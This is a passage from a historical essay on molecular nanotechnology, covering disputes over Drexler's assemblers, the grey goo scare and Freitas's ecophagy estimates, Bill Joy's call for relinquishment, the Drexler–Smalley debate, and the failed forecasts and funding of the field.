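Garfinkel had shown Drexler's papers to chemists and physicists. Robert Silby of MIT objected that molecules vibrate and bend, so they would not behave like rigid machine parts. Garfinkel added that a robot arm could probably pick up a single atom, since lone atoms stick to almost anything, but might lack the energy to let it go. Proteins move groups of atoms, but each protein handles only one or two kinds, and he doubted that any arm could grip arbitrary pieces of arbitrary molecules. Rick Danheiser, also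 of MIT, thought that some rings of atoms in Drexler's mechanical computer could not exist.

Drexler answered point by point. He said that he had calculated the effects of vibration, and that machines can work even though their parts bend. He conceded that he had sometimes written as if assemblers would handle single atoms, when in general they would add small reactive groups. The arm would not need to grip everything, he said, because it would hold specialised tools with standard handles. He argued that chemists call the rings unstable because they react on contact with one another, and that parts fixed inside a machine would never touch. Drexler telephoned Danheiser, who by Drexler's account agreed with him.

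Drexler had the stronger argument about the rings but was less convincing about the tools. Garfinkel replied that having a tool do the gripping only restated the problem, and asked how a limited set of tools could build such a wide range of products. Drexler pointed to organic chemistry, living organisms and home workshops, where limited tools do make many different things. Those comparisons make the idea reasonable, but they do not show that a tool can place a reactive group and release it.

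They also disagreed about who had to prove what. Garfinkel complained that nobody can prove that something cannot exist, and that if he found a mistake, Drexler could draw another arrangement of atoms. Drexler said he had yet to meet a major technical criticism that did not "evaporate once it is examined". Both were probably right, so the lack of a refutation is weak evidence for assemblers. There are countless possible designs, and a critic can rule out only the few that someone has drawn in detail.

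Tone worsened the dispute. Garfinkel had written of a "cult of Nanotechnology" and disliked Drexler's habit of describing what the technology "will" do. Drexler replied that he meant his designs only to show what was physically possible, but in the same exchange he called nanotechnology "effectively inevitable". He also said that he urged his audiences to be "harshly critical" of anything labelled nanotechnology, starting with his own ideas.

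The next major dispute, an angrier one, began in April 1996, when *Scientific American* published a report by staff writer Gary Stix on Foresight's latest conference. Judging by the complaints, Stix likened the participants to acolytes and ended with "cargo cult science", Richard Feynman's phrase for work that imitates the form of science without its substance. He also reported that many experimenters discounted Drexler's programme, and described objections that David Jones had raised in *Nature*.

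Foresight put a long rebuttal on its website and collected supporters' letters. Its *Foresight Debate with Scientific American* lists 17 correspondents, including both funders of the Grand Prize and several people from software and computer companies. Carl Feynman, the physicist's son, gave the best reply. He wrote that analysing machines nobody has built yet doesn't make nanotechnology a cargo cult, since astronautics did the same before Sputnik and wasn't one. David Naegle admitted that nanotechnology attracted some "wacky" ideas but wanted the magazine to judge the field's central premise.

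Others drew too much from the article's faults, since a weak magazine article is poor evidence about chemistry, whichever side it favours. Don Klemencic argued that if Stix could find nothing stronger in six pages, readers should conclude that nobody had yet identified a strong technical obstacle. The magazine printed four letters that August, three of them critical, including a short one from Drexler that directed readers to the rebuttal. Its editors replied that the rebuttal contained few specific errors. Five years later they published Drexler's *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001), in which he made his own case.

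Foresight kept inviting mainstream scientists. Its November 1998 conference drew about 300 people, more than 120 of them from universities and government laboratories, and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Steven Chu gave the keynote. MIT Technology Review reported that Drexler used his own speech to attack his critics and declare that "there is no controversy". Nobody stood up to argue. The reporter thought the enthusiasts and the researchers were "floating past each other", and several scientists said they just wanted to discuss results they could test. Foresight had attracted experts, but many of them came for one another's work and ignored the assemblers.

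### Why did so few scientists join?

Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) examined several fields for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that wanted lessons for funding research on the risks of advanced AI. Muehlhauser concluded that hostility between advocates and neighbouring scientists had plausibly slowed the growth of molecular nanotechnology and cryonics. He attributed the hostility partly to the advocates, who had sought publicity before doing much technical work and had disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields (chemists, in the case of nanotechnology).

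The record supports much of this. Drexler published a technical paper in 1981, but his detailed technical book, *Nanosystems*, came out in 1992, six years after *Engines of Creation*. In *Looking Forward*, the first chapter of a popular book from 1991, Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit wrote that their new field would replace "chemistry as we know it", a claim unlikely to win chemists over. Some researchers dismissed Drexler's work in turn. Edward Wolf, who had run the national nanofabrication laboratory at Cornell, told Platt that he hadn't considered it "important enough to read".

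Ties to cryonics added to the distance between Foresight and chemists. Merkle was a director of Alcor, a cryonics organisation, and Drexler sat on its scientific advisory board. In his 1998 speech, Drexler called it a "national disgrace" that health policy left cryonics out. A chemist interested in molecular machines might not have wanted to be associated with cryonics, although assemblers could work even if no frozen patient could be repaired.

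Muehlhauser qualified his conclusion with "plausibly" and "in part", and said that after a fairly thorough look at bioethics he had studied the other fields in a "quicker and more impressionistic" way. He also chose his cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk, so they are not a representative sample of new fields. Not all chemists were hostile to the enthusiasts, and Danheiser told Garfinkel that they were doing "a great service" by making chemistry glamorous to students.

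A simpler explanation for at least some of the slow growth is that chemists may have stayed away because they thought assemblers would not work or saw no experiment they could do next, which better manners would not have changed. George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist and a pioneer of molecular self-assembly, told MIT Technology Review that enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had if anything fallen as real expertise grew. Other nanometre-scale research expanded very quickly in the same years, often under the name "nanotechnology", which Drexler had made popular.

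In 2001 the United States began a large National Nanotechnology Initiative. Drexler writes in the anniversary edition that its organisers deliberately invited no speakers on molecular manufacturing and spent no money on it. He blamed a misreading of his book, which had led the public to expect swarms of tiny robots that would turn the world into grey goo. Foresight's own history holds Drexler more responsible, because he had described what such swarms might do and scientists did not want to be blamed for dangers they considered impossible.

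## Where did the fear of grey goo come from, and what became of it?

Scientists worried about self-copying machines before anyone proposed building them from molecules. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits the physicist Freeman Dyson with one of the earliest warnings, in a 1972 lecture on the prospect of self-reproducing machines in the next century. Drexler brought the worry to most of its audience with *Engines of Creation*, where he wrote that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People who followed nanotechnology already called this the grey goo problem, though he noted that the machines need not be grey or gooey.

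### The arithmetic and what it leaves out

With Drexler's copying time of 1,000 seconds, the number of machines after t seconds is

N = 2^(t/1000)

This gives about 69 billion machines after ten hours. A machine of a billion carbon atoms weighs only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so together they would weigh little more than a milligram, and they would not become a problem until the next day.

| Time | Doublings | The machines would outweigh |
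|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | A milligram |
| 18 hours | 66 | A ton |
| 30 hours | 108 | All living things |
| 38 hours | 138 | The Earth |

The last line is absurd, as Drexler knew, because the formula gives the speed of growth without any limits from raw materials, energy, waste heat or copying errors.

Copying errors slow the growth least. If one copy in ten never works, the population grows by a factor of 1.9 per cycle instead of 2, and after ten hours there are about 11 billion working machines instead of 69 billion. They would reach 69 billion in less than another hour. An error could also turn a safe replicator into a dangerous one. Drexler thought designers could prevent this by storing spare copies of the instructions. He also observed that most computer programs fail when they are changed at random, so machines that run on them would probably break before they evolved.

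The other three limits received little numerical study until April 2000, when Robert Freitas published *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). He calculated how quickly replicators could consume the living world, a process he called ecophagy. Freitas worked at Zyvex, the nanotechnology company of Jim Von Ehr, a Foresight donor, and he thanked Merkle and Yudkowsky for comments on his draft.

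Replicators made of diamond-like material would need carbon, so they would eat forests rather than rocks. Carbon makes up about 23 per cent of living matter by weight but only 0.03 per cent of the Earth's crust. They would also need scarcer elements, and in the designs that existed at the time, a shortage of sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower. Energy would be short too, because diamond stores more chemical energy than wood or flesh, and replicators might not get enough from their food to turn all of it into copies. The organisms they ate would still die, and the unused carbon could escape as carbon dioxide.

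Replicators that escaped by accident from a single laboratory and drifted on the wind would take about 30 days to cover the planet, but an attacker who released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut that to about six hours.

Waste heat sets the most severe limit. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it can radiate more only by becoming warmer. Freitas calculated how long the last doubling must take if the planet is to stay below a chosen temperature:

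time for last doubling = heat released ÷ (heat the Earth radiates − sunlight it absorbs)

He estimated that converting 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter would release 100 million joules per kilogram, or 5 × 10²³ joules in all. In his model, a planet 4°C warmer would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it absorbed from the Sun. The replicators' last doubling would therefore take roughly 20 months (about 5 × 10⁷ seconds). With no limit on heat, replicators that copied themselves every 100 seconds could in theory convert all the living matter in about two hours.

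Freitas gave 20 months as the time for complete ecophagy, but his formula covers only the last doubling. Elsewhere in the paper he doubles the result to allow for earlier generations, which heat would also slow down. Doing the same here would bring the total to about three years. If he left this step out by mistake, his estimate is too pessimistic.

Freitas concluded that people could detect every version he examined in time to respond. Fast replicators would create hot spots visible to satellites, and slow ones would leave years for a search. This conclusion is weakest for "grey dust", a cloud of airborne replicators sustained by sunlight and carbon dioxide. The cloud would go from dimming the Sun by 1 per cent to blocking it completely in about three and a half hours. Better dust monitors might give an earlier warning, but people would still have to remove the dust. Freitas proposed launching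 88 kilograms of net-carrying nanorobots from each of a million sites, which would require a mature nanotechnology industry.

In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, posted to the Extropians' email list, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing "hard numbers" to a debate full of generalities, then said he had "a number of concerns". Freitas's numbers depended on designs that nobody had built. If replicators wasted a thousandth as much energy as he assumed, which Drexler thought possible in theory, the heat limit would be a thousand times looser, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this.

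### Why did the promoters spread the warning?

Drexler could hardly promise the benefits of self-copying machines without admitting the danger, since both came from rapid copying. The warning may also have made the technology seem more real, because it assumed the machines could work.

Drexler considered several ways to stop nanotechnology research and rejected them all. Individual scientists could refuse to take part, but others would continue. A ban in the democracies would let more repressive states take the lead. A worldwide treaty would need a clear line between permitted and forbidden work, but ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps. Inspectors would also have to find laboratories whose products were microscopic. He wrote that only policing "on a totalitarian scale" could stop the work for good, and he considered that about as dangerous as the threat it was meant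 to prevent.

Drexler wanted the democracies to develop assemblers first and use their lead to build defences. Factories would use assemblers limited to making approved products. Researchers would work in sealed laboratories the size of a thumb, with a workspace no wider than a hair and a charge that would burn the contents if anyone broke in. His 1991 book with Peterson and Pergamit proposed letting people try whatever they liked inside such laboratories while regulating what they built outside. He also wanted engineers to develop "active shields", swarms of defensive machines that would work somewhat like an immune system.

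Drexler acknowledged a gap in this plan. Dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than the shields, so there would be a period when someone could build them before any defence was possible. He relied on the leading countries to stay far enough ahead to be careful, and on their institutions to keep them from abusing their power. These are political hopes that the engineering calculations do not support.

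A workshop that Foresight co-sponsored in Monterey, California, in February 1999 also drafted safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology, and the institute released a version in June 2000. Under the guidelines, developers were not to build replicators that could copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines also discouraged designs that could evolve and called for ways to limit and trace any self-copying system. One safe approach was Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which the machines carry no plans of their own and stop when an outside computer stops sending instructions. The guidelines were voluntary, and they were never really tested because there were no assemblers to regulate. When Foresight's supporters prepared to discuss regulation in 2000, the institute asked them to read Freitas's paper first.

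Freitas went further than voluntary rules and called for an immediate international moratorium on building non-biological machines that forage and copy themselves, though he wanted computer simulations to continue. He also recommended satellite surveillance and a long-term research programme on defences.

### Bill Joy's call to give up the research

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted to stop much more. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* (2000), he recalled that reading *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s had calmed him, because abundance seemed to be coming anyway. Physicists later persuaded him that nanotechnology would not work soon, if at all. Then, in the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics made from single molecules were now practical. Joy reread Drexler's book and found some of the proposed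 safeguards "naive". He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but it had not happened by 2020.

Joy feared genetic engineering and robotics as well as nanotechnology. Nuclear weapons had needed government laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and he worried that knowledge alone might soon be enough to cause mass destruction. He mentioned the risk of a laboratory accident with grey goo, and weapons that would kill only in one region or only people with certain genes. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", according to a news report reproduced by IATP, an agricultural policy institute. By this he meant limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons, and The Register (2000) reported that he wanted a similar verification system for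 the new technologies.

That precedent only partly supports Joy's case. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and most countries later joined a treaty against them. But the treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running a huge weapons programme. The ban also restricted weapons but not most of biology, whereas Joy wanted limits on knowledge itself.

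Advocates gave different reasons for rejecting relinquishment. Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, placed Joy in a long "procession of theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" who had attacked the pursuit of knowledge. This argument about freedom would not persuade a reader who thought the danger was real. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist whose forecasts were among those that had alarmed Joy, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were a better response than relinquishment.

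In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle later made the most careful case against relinquishment. They argued that a ban would make the world more dangerous because it would fail to stop the research and would mainly slow down responsible groups, who would otherwise be building defences. Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion also requires that the defences work and that working on them does not speed up the development of the weapons. Joy doubted that the defences would work, objecting that a shield might attack the living world it was supposed to protect, much as an immune system can attack its own body.

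The two sides agreed more about grey goo itself than their language suggests. Freitas and Foresight both opposed building replicators that could live in the wild. Joy disagreed with them mainly about the research that might eventually make such machines possible.

### From *Prey* to the Royal Society

Joy's essay spread the fear well beyond Foresight's circle. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, writes that it introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One such group, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until safety questions were settled. The moratorium would have included work on coatings and fine particles. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* featured swarms of murderous nanobots. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* notes that Freeman Dyson, who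 had raised the general worry thirty years earlier, wrote a review sceptical of them.

In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology and had sought the Royal Society's views. Headlines connected him with grey goo. In a newspaper article in July 2004, he said that he had never used the expression and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. He was concerned that the technology might have unforeseen health and environmental effects.

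By then the British government had commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Their report, also published in July 2004, dealt with grey goo in an annex and found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating mechanical nanorobots in the foreseeable future. It gave far more attention to manufactured nanoparticles, which companies were already putting into products. The panel wanted regulators to treat these particles as new chemicals and people to avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis, describes nanoparticle safety as the one policy issue on which a broad consensus was forming.

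### What Drexler withdrew in 2004

The month before, Drexler had published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* with Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. They argued that a factory could make products, including another factory, without any free-living replicators. Its molecular tools would be fixed in place and depend on outside power, special chemicals and instructions, so like a lathe, they could not escape and multiply. The number of factories might still double repeatedly, but only while people kept supplying them.

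This was less of a change than the publicity suggested. Drexler had described desktop factories of this kind in *Nanosystems* in 1992, and in 1986 he had already written that containing simple replicators "seems no great challenge". He considered theft and deliberate abuse the harder problem. He therefore had the technical reason for dropping free-living replicators twelve years before he made it the subject of a paper. The damage that grey goo had done to his field probably explains the timing better. In Drexler (2004), *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he complained that the fear had hampered rational debate, and a press release, Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), referred to an "overactive fear".

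| Question | Drexler in 1986 | Phoenix and Drexler in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the laws of physics allow a runaway replicator? | Yes | Yes |
| Will manufacturing use free-living replicators? | Yes, in vats | No, fixed machinery is simpler and more efficient |
| Could ordinary production cause a runaway? | Yes, unless designers take precautions | No, if factories follow the new design |
| Could someone build a runaway on purpose? | Yes | Yes, with great difficulty and little incentive |
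| What is the greater danger? | Theft, abuse and oppressive states | Other weapons and an arms race |

Press accounts often missed the last two lines. University of Toronto Magazine reported that Drexler had "consigned" grey goo to myth, because natural chemicals are too varied for one machine to eat both a dandelion and a lion. Phoenix's centre was more careful in *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology*, which calls the scenario "unlikely, but still possible". Phoenix and Drexler wanted governments to ban anything resembling a dangerous replicator. They worried more about weapons that did not copy themselves, since these would be easier to build and armies would have more reason to pay for them.

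Freitas had also thought that replicators able to eat the biosphere were very unlikely to arise by accident, and that deliberate attacks would be harder to stop. An attacker could let the machines multiply quietly, then switch them all from copying to destroying. The defenders' only remaining advantage, he wrote, would then be their preparation.

Grey goo is therefore a poor example of a failed forecast. Drexler gave no date for it, and his warning applied only if someone built replicating assemblers, which nobody has done. The expectation that such machines would arrive soon, which Joy shared, did fail.

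## When were molecular assemblers expected, and why do they not exist?

Drexler disliked giving dates. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter of a popular book he co-wrote, called the timetable for nanotechnology "unpredictable" in 1991. At a Senate hearing a year later, Al Gore asked him what to expect by 2010 if the field got the kind of support biotechnology had received over the previous ten years. Drexler answered that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast research would advance. He then gave his usual reply, that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications.

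Fifteen years from the hearing was 2007. Drexler had said only that such a date would be unsurprising, which left open whether he thought a later one more likely. Gore had also assumed funding that never came. Drexler's next estimates were plainer. According to the Foresight Institute, in 1994 he told people who looked forward to the benefits to plan on 20 years, and people who feared that a competitor would get there first to plan on 10. He called both figures "conservative", presumably because a careful planner allows for benefits arriving late and threats arriving early. Read as forecasts, the figures give a range of 2004 to 2014.

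Other people's dates varied more. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reported in a review of *Engines of Creation* that Drexler expected the main developments in under fifty years, and agreed with him. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected the technology to be in use against poverty and disease by the 2020s. Two years later he named 2025 as the most likely year for advanced nanotechnology. The science historian James Burke predicted in 2013 that home fabricators would be common by 2042. David Berube, a scholar of science communication, gave the longest estimate, at least 50 years, at a meeting described in Foresight Institute's *National Academy meeting on molecular manufacturing, part 2*. Drexler and Chris Phoenix said a decade might be enough, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed, according to Open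 Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015).

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, reported by Moravec | 1986 | Under fifty years | Open until about 2036 |
| Drexler, to Gore | 1992 | Fifteen years "would not be surprising" | Nothing by 2007; funding never came |
| Drexler | 1994 | Plan on 10 or 20 years | Missed |
| Five experts in *Wired* | 1995 | 2000 to 2025 | All missed |
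| Kurzweil | 2005 | Advanced nanotechnology in 2025 | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Widespread use in manufacturing by the late 2020s | Open |
| Berube | Mid-2000s | At least 50 years | Open |
| Burke | 2013 | Home fabricators common by 2042 | Open |
| Drexler and Phoenix | 2015 | Possibly within a decade, if well funded | Funding never came |

Some of the forecasts, including the two longest, are still open, so not all of them have failed. But the expected wait did not get shorter as the years passed. Drexler told *Wired* in 1995 that assemblers were 20 years away, and Kurzweil gave a similar estimate for advanced nanotechnology in 2005. In 2018 the Foresight Institute itself wondered whether the technology "always appears to be about 20 years in the future".

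Some forecasters extrapolated from computer chips instead. Patrick Arnett of IBM, whom Drexler and his co-authors quoted in 1991, thought that transistors would reach the scale of atoms around 2020 if the trend held. A 1993 prediction from *Wired*, preserved in a database at Elon University, had devices shrinking to molecular dimensions around 2015. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council made a slower estimate. It started from chips with wires 90 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide and supposed that the width would halve every five years. After 40 years, or eight halvings, that gives

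90 ÷ 2⁸ ≈ 0.35 nanometres

which is roughly the scale of single atoms. The committee warned that silicon transistors would stop working before they got that small. Even if the trend did continue to 2046, it would produce very fine patterns on a surface and not a machine that could build copies of itself.

### The *Wired* poll as a test of bundling

In 1995 *Wired* asked five experts to predict when nanotechnology would reach several milestones, including the molecular assembler, the nanocomputer (a computer with parts the size of molecules) and machines that repair cells. The last column below shows the number of years between each expert's earliest and latest dates for these three.

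| Respondent | Field | Assembler | Years between the three dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Birge | Chemistry | 2005 | 35 |
| Donald Brenner | Materials science | 2025 | 15 |
| K. Eric Drexler | Molecular nanotechnology | 2015 | 3 |
| J. Storrs Hall | Computer science | 2010 | 40 |
| Richard Smalley | Chemistry | 2000 | 100 |

The average date for the assembler was 2011. Drexler's own date was later than the other four respondents' average of 2010, so he wasn't unusually optimistic on this question. He differed from the others in expecting everything to come at once. If an assembler can build almost any stable structure, it can also build computers and repair machines, so they should follow quickly. The other respondents evidently thought each would need its own long programme of research.

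Drexler's estimate of three years seems short even by his own reasoning, because cell repair also requires biological knowledge that assemblers alone cannot provide. He may have expected biologists or automated engineering to provide it in the meantime, but then his forecast for medicine depended on both the assemblers and this knowledge arriving on time.

The poll also suggests that belonging to the community was not enough to make a person's beliefs cluster tightly. Hall was as much an insider as Drexler and moderated sci.nanotech, the discussion group where Keith Henson had posted his essay, but Hall's dates were still 40 years apart. Drexler's beliefs seem to have clustered because of his particular argument about what assemblers could do.

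A poll of five people can't establish much, and they may have had different devices in mind. Smalley gave the poll's earliest date for an assembler, and six years later he was the best-known opponent of the idea. His answers make the most sense if he was imagining something modest, perhaps a tool that could carry out a few reactions at chosen places. In 1995, such a device might have seemed five years away without implying that everything else would soon follow.

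### Smalley against Drexler

Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later told Drexler that it had got him started in nanotechnology. He shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering buckminsterfullerene, a carbon molecule. In November 1997 he gave the keynote speech at Foresight's fifth conference. *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* reports that when Pescovitz asked him there how long it would be until nanotechnology took off, Smalley saw "no sensible way of telling".

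Smalley already had two objections, which he called fat fingers and sticky fingers. A robot hand that places single atoms needs fingers smaller than atoms, but the fingers have to be made of atoms. The hand also has to let go of each atom, and atoms tend to bond to whatever touches them. It must also control the 10 or 20 neighbouring atoms that take part in the reaction. Each can move in three directions, which makes up to 60 separate motions to control. At this stage Smalley thought that putting a catalyst or an enzyme at the end of the finger could solve these problems.

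He also doubted that assemblers would bring abundance, which he thought depended on their being tiny. A coffee cup could hold about 250 trillion machines a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. If each placed a million atoms a second, Drexler's figure, they could make a cheeseburger of roughly 10²⁵ atoms in about 11 hours. If the machines were a centimetre across, the cup would hold only 250 of them, and the cheeseburger would take more than a billion years. This is a good objection to self-contained robots, each with its own computer and power supply, but a weaker one to the factories in *Nanosystems*, where vast numbers of tiny tools share larger equipment.

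Smalley went further in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001. The article opens with the question of how soon Drexler's robots will appear and the answer "never". Hal Finney, introducing it to the Extropians' list, said it offered little to anyone who already knew Smalley's criticisms. Drexler responded with an open letter in 2003, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December with three further letters. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

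Drexler first objected that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would hold a reactive molecule and push it into place, and the atoms inside the molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours without help. This was true of *Nanosystems*, but in 1986 he had written of machines that bond atoms together a few at a time, and in 1990 he had conceded that he sometimes wrote as if assemblers would handle single atoms. Smalley was therefore criticising an idea that Drexler's own writing had suggested. Smalley replied that a whole molecule would need even more fingers than a single atom, because it has more atoms to control.

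Smalley then challenged Drexler's comparison of assemblers with enzymes and ribosomes. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, and water-based chemistry cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler meant some enzyme-like chemistry that worked without water, it had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Chemists already make diamond and semiconductors from hot gases, without water, and he wanted to add control over where each reaction happens. This was a fair reply, although it meant he could rely less on ribosomes and other biological machines as evidence for assemblers.

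The last disagreement was about whether a robot arm could control chemical reactions. Smalley compared a reaction to love, which nobody can cause by pushing a boy and a girl together. He argued that molecules pushed together by a robot arm would react, but usually in the wrong way. Drexler had said that an engineer who got the wrong product could change the conditions or choose another target. Smalley expected the reactions that worked reliably to make "a very, very short list".

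Richard Jones, a physicist who also doubted Drexler's programme, thought that Smalley's argument would rule out ordinary chemistry too. In *If biology is so smart*, on his blog Soft Machines, Jones pointed out that reactions in a flask also involve many atoms moving in many directions, and nobody guides them. Chemists picture the possible arrangements of the atoms as a landscape in which height stands for energy. The starting materials lie in one valley and the product in another, with a pass between them. The atoms nearly always go over the pass, because every other route is a much steeper climb. Holding the molecules in position removes some of the motions and should make the wrong routes less likely.

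Jones also cited an experiment in which a team led by Saw-Wai Hla used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can image and move single atoms, to join two molecules of iodobenzene into one of biphenyl. The team worked at 20 degrees above absolute zero, and positioning the molecules was not enough to make them react, so it also had to inject electrons.

Neither man had an experiment that could settle the dispute. Drexler wrote that his analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny", but Open Philanthropy later found it hard to locate nanoscientists who knew his work well, so the scrutiny cannot have been very heavy. Smalley treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an admission that the idea could not work, which doesn't follow. He closed by complaining that Drexler had "scared our children", after reading 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren,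 nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

Drexler had ended his open letter with a remark of Smalley's own, that a scientist who calls something possible probably expects it too soon, while one who calls it impossible is probably mistaken. The first half of the remark fits the dates above, which were too early.

### The 2006 review

Two days after the magazine published the debate, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act became law. It called for a study of whether materials and devices could be manufactured by molecular self-assembly, in which molecules drift about and join by themselves, as water molecules do when they form ice. Drexler was proposing a different method, but the study committee chose to consider his kind of system as well.

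National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the resulting report, explains why complicated products need more than self-assembly. If each step goes wrong with probability e, the chance of completing N steps without a mistake is

P = (1 − e)ᴺ ≈ exp(−eN)

If a machine of a billion atoms is assembled one atom per step, an error rate of one in a million leaves practically no chance of a perfect copy. An error rate of one in ten billion gives about a 90 per cent chance. Cells could not copy DNA as accurately as they do without correcting their mistakes. Drexler's factories would also have to correct errors, or be designed to run with some faulty parts.

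The committee wrote that the speed, accuracy and efficiency such factories might reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", because the key ideas had not been demonstrated in the laboratory. A computer model may show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the long-term vision, and Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* presented this as the committee's main message.

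Both sides could find support in the committee's findings. Open Philanthropy notes that the committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. The committee was also much more careful than the Royal Society's panel, which dismissed molecular manufacturing in 2004 based on very few sources, including the Drexler–Smalley letters and the opinion of one chemist.

The committee compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets and with recent studies of space elevators. Tsiolkovsky was right, and the first satellite reached orbit 54 years later, but nobody has built a space elevator. Sound calculations about a machine that nobody can make yet therefore don't establish whether it will ever be built.

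### Jones's objections

Jones thought the arguments had become sterile, and in Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* he tried to turn them into research questions. The first question concerned the gears and bearings in Drexler's pictures. These parts are so small that a large share of their atoms lie on the surface, and many of their bonds are strained. Surface atoms often rearrange into a more stable pattern. Experiments had found that some tiny diamonds form a graphite-like outer layer, and a gear that did this would lose its designed shape.

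Heat adds to the problem, because it would make the supports flex and jiggle as much as the parts they hold. Drexler had calculated that a positioning arm could keep its tip steady to within the width of an atom. Jones accepted that this precision was necessary but doubted it was enough for a complicated mechanism with many moving parts. He also cited simulations in which friction between diamond surfaces was much higher than *Nanosystems* had assumed. That friction would heat the machinery, making its parts more likely to rearrange.

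The next two problems involved designs that existed only in outline. Drexler's electric motor needed metal parts with stable surfaces, separated by extremely precise gaps. His factories needed an interior free of stray molecules, yet they had to take in raw materials and deliver products. Drexler pointed to the pumps in cell membranes, which admit some molecules and exclude others. Jones replied that those pumps work because they are flexible, and that they still let some wrong molecules through. A factory would have to keep out water and oxygen almost perfectly.

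Jones's last question was how to develop molecular assemblers. Robert Freitas wanted to improve scanning-probe microscopes until they could build structures directly. Drexler preferred to start with proteins and DNA in water, use them to make better tools, and move in stages to hard, dry machinery. In one version he described to Open Philanthropy, a printer working in liquid would uncover chosen spots on a surface, and building blocks drifting past would stick to them. The first half of this plan appealed to Jones, who told Open Philanthropy (2014) that he was more hopeful about soft machines, which exploit random motion as living cells do, than about scaled-down mechanical engineering. But he couldn't see how anyone would get from soft machines to hard ones, since the two need opposite environments and opposite design principles.

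Jones's objections count more against the predicted dates than against assemblers themselves. They do not show that assemblers are impossible, and he did not claim they did. But he called a 15-year timeline for a factory "simply not credible". Meeting it would have required answering all six questions in that time, and nobody had begun work on most of them.

### Was it a lack of money?

The advocates also blamed a lack of funding. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and by 2015 its budget was more than $1.5 billion a year. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) describes its aim as speeding up the discovery and use of nanotechnology in general. The initiative's organisers had left out molecular manufacturing, as Drexler complained. *The New Atlantis* argued that members of Congress had wanted to fund molecular manufacturing,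 quoting a senator who spoke of building "atom by atom", but that virtually all the money went to more ordinary research.

Officials sometimes sounded supportive. When Drexler told the National Academy meeting that his goal was feasible, Clayton Teague, who ran the initiative's coordination office, said that he agreed "very much" and that everyone there considered it important. There is no sign that a programme followed. In 2013 the Foresight Institute's total revenue was about $814,000, and that of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a related charity, was $2,194.

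Jones denied any conspiracy. Few scientists had applied for grants to work on assemblers, he wrote, because few thought the devices had "the remotest chance of working". If someone had sent him a proposal for a $50 million programme, he would have rejected it but offered $2 million for preliminary studies. He later estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly. That total is a tenth of what the initiative spent in a single year, so the money was available if enough scientists had wanted it. Some of their reluctance may have arisen because the advocates had alienated chemists, as Muehlhauser argued.

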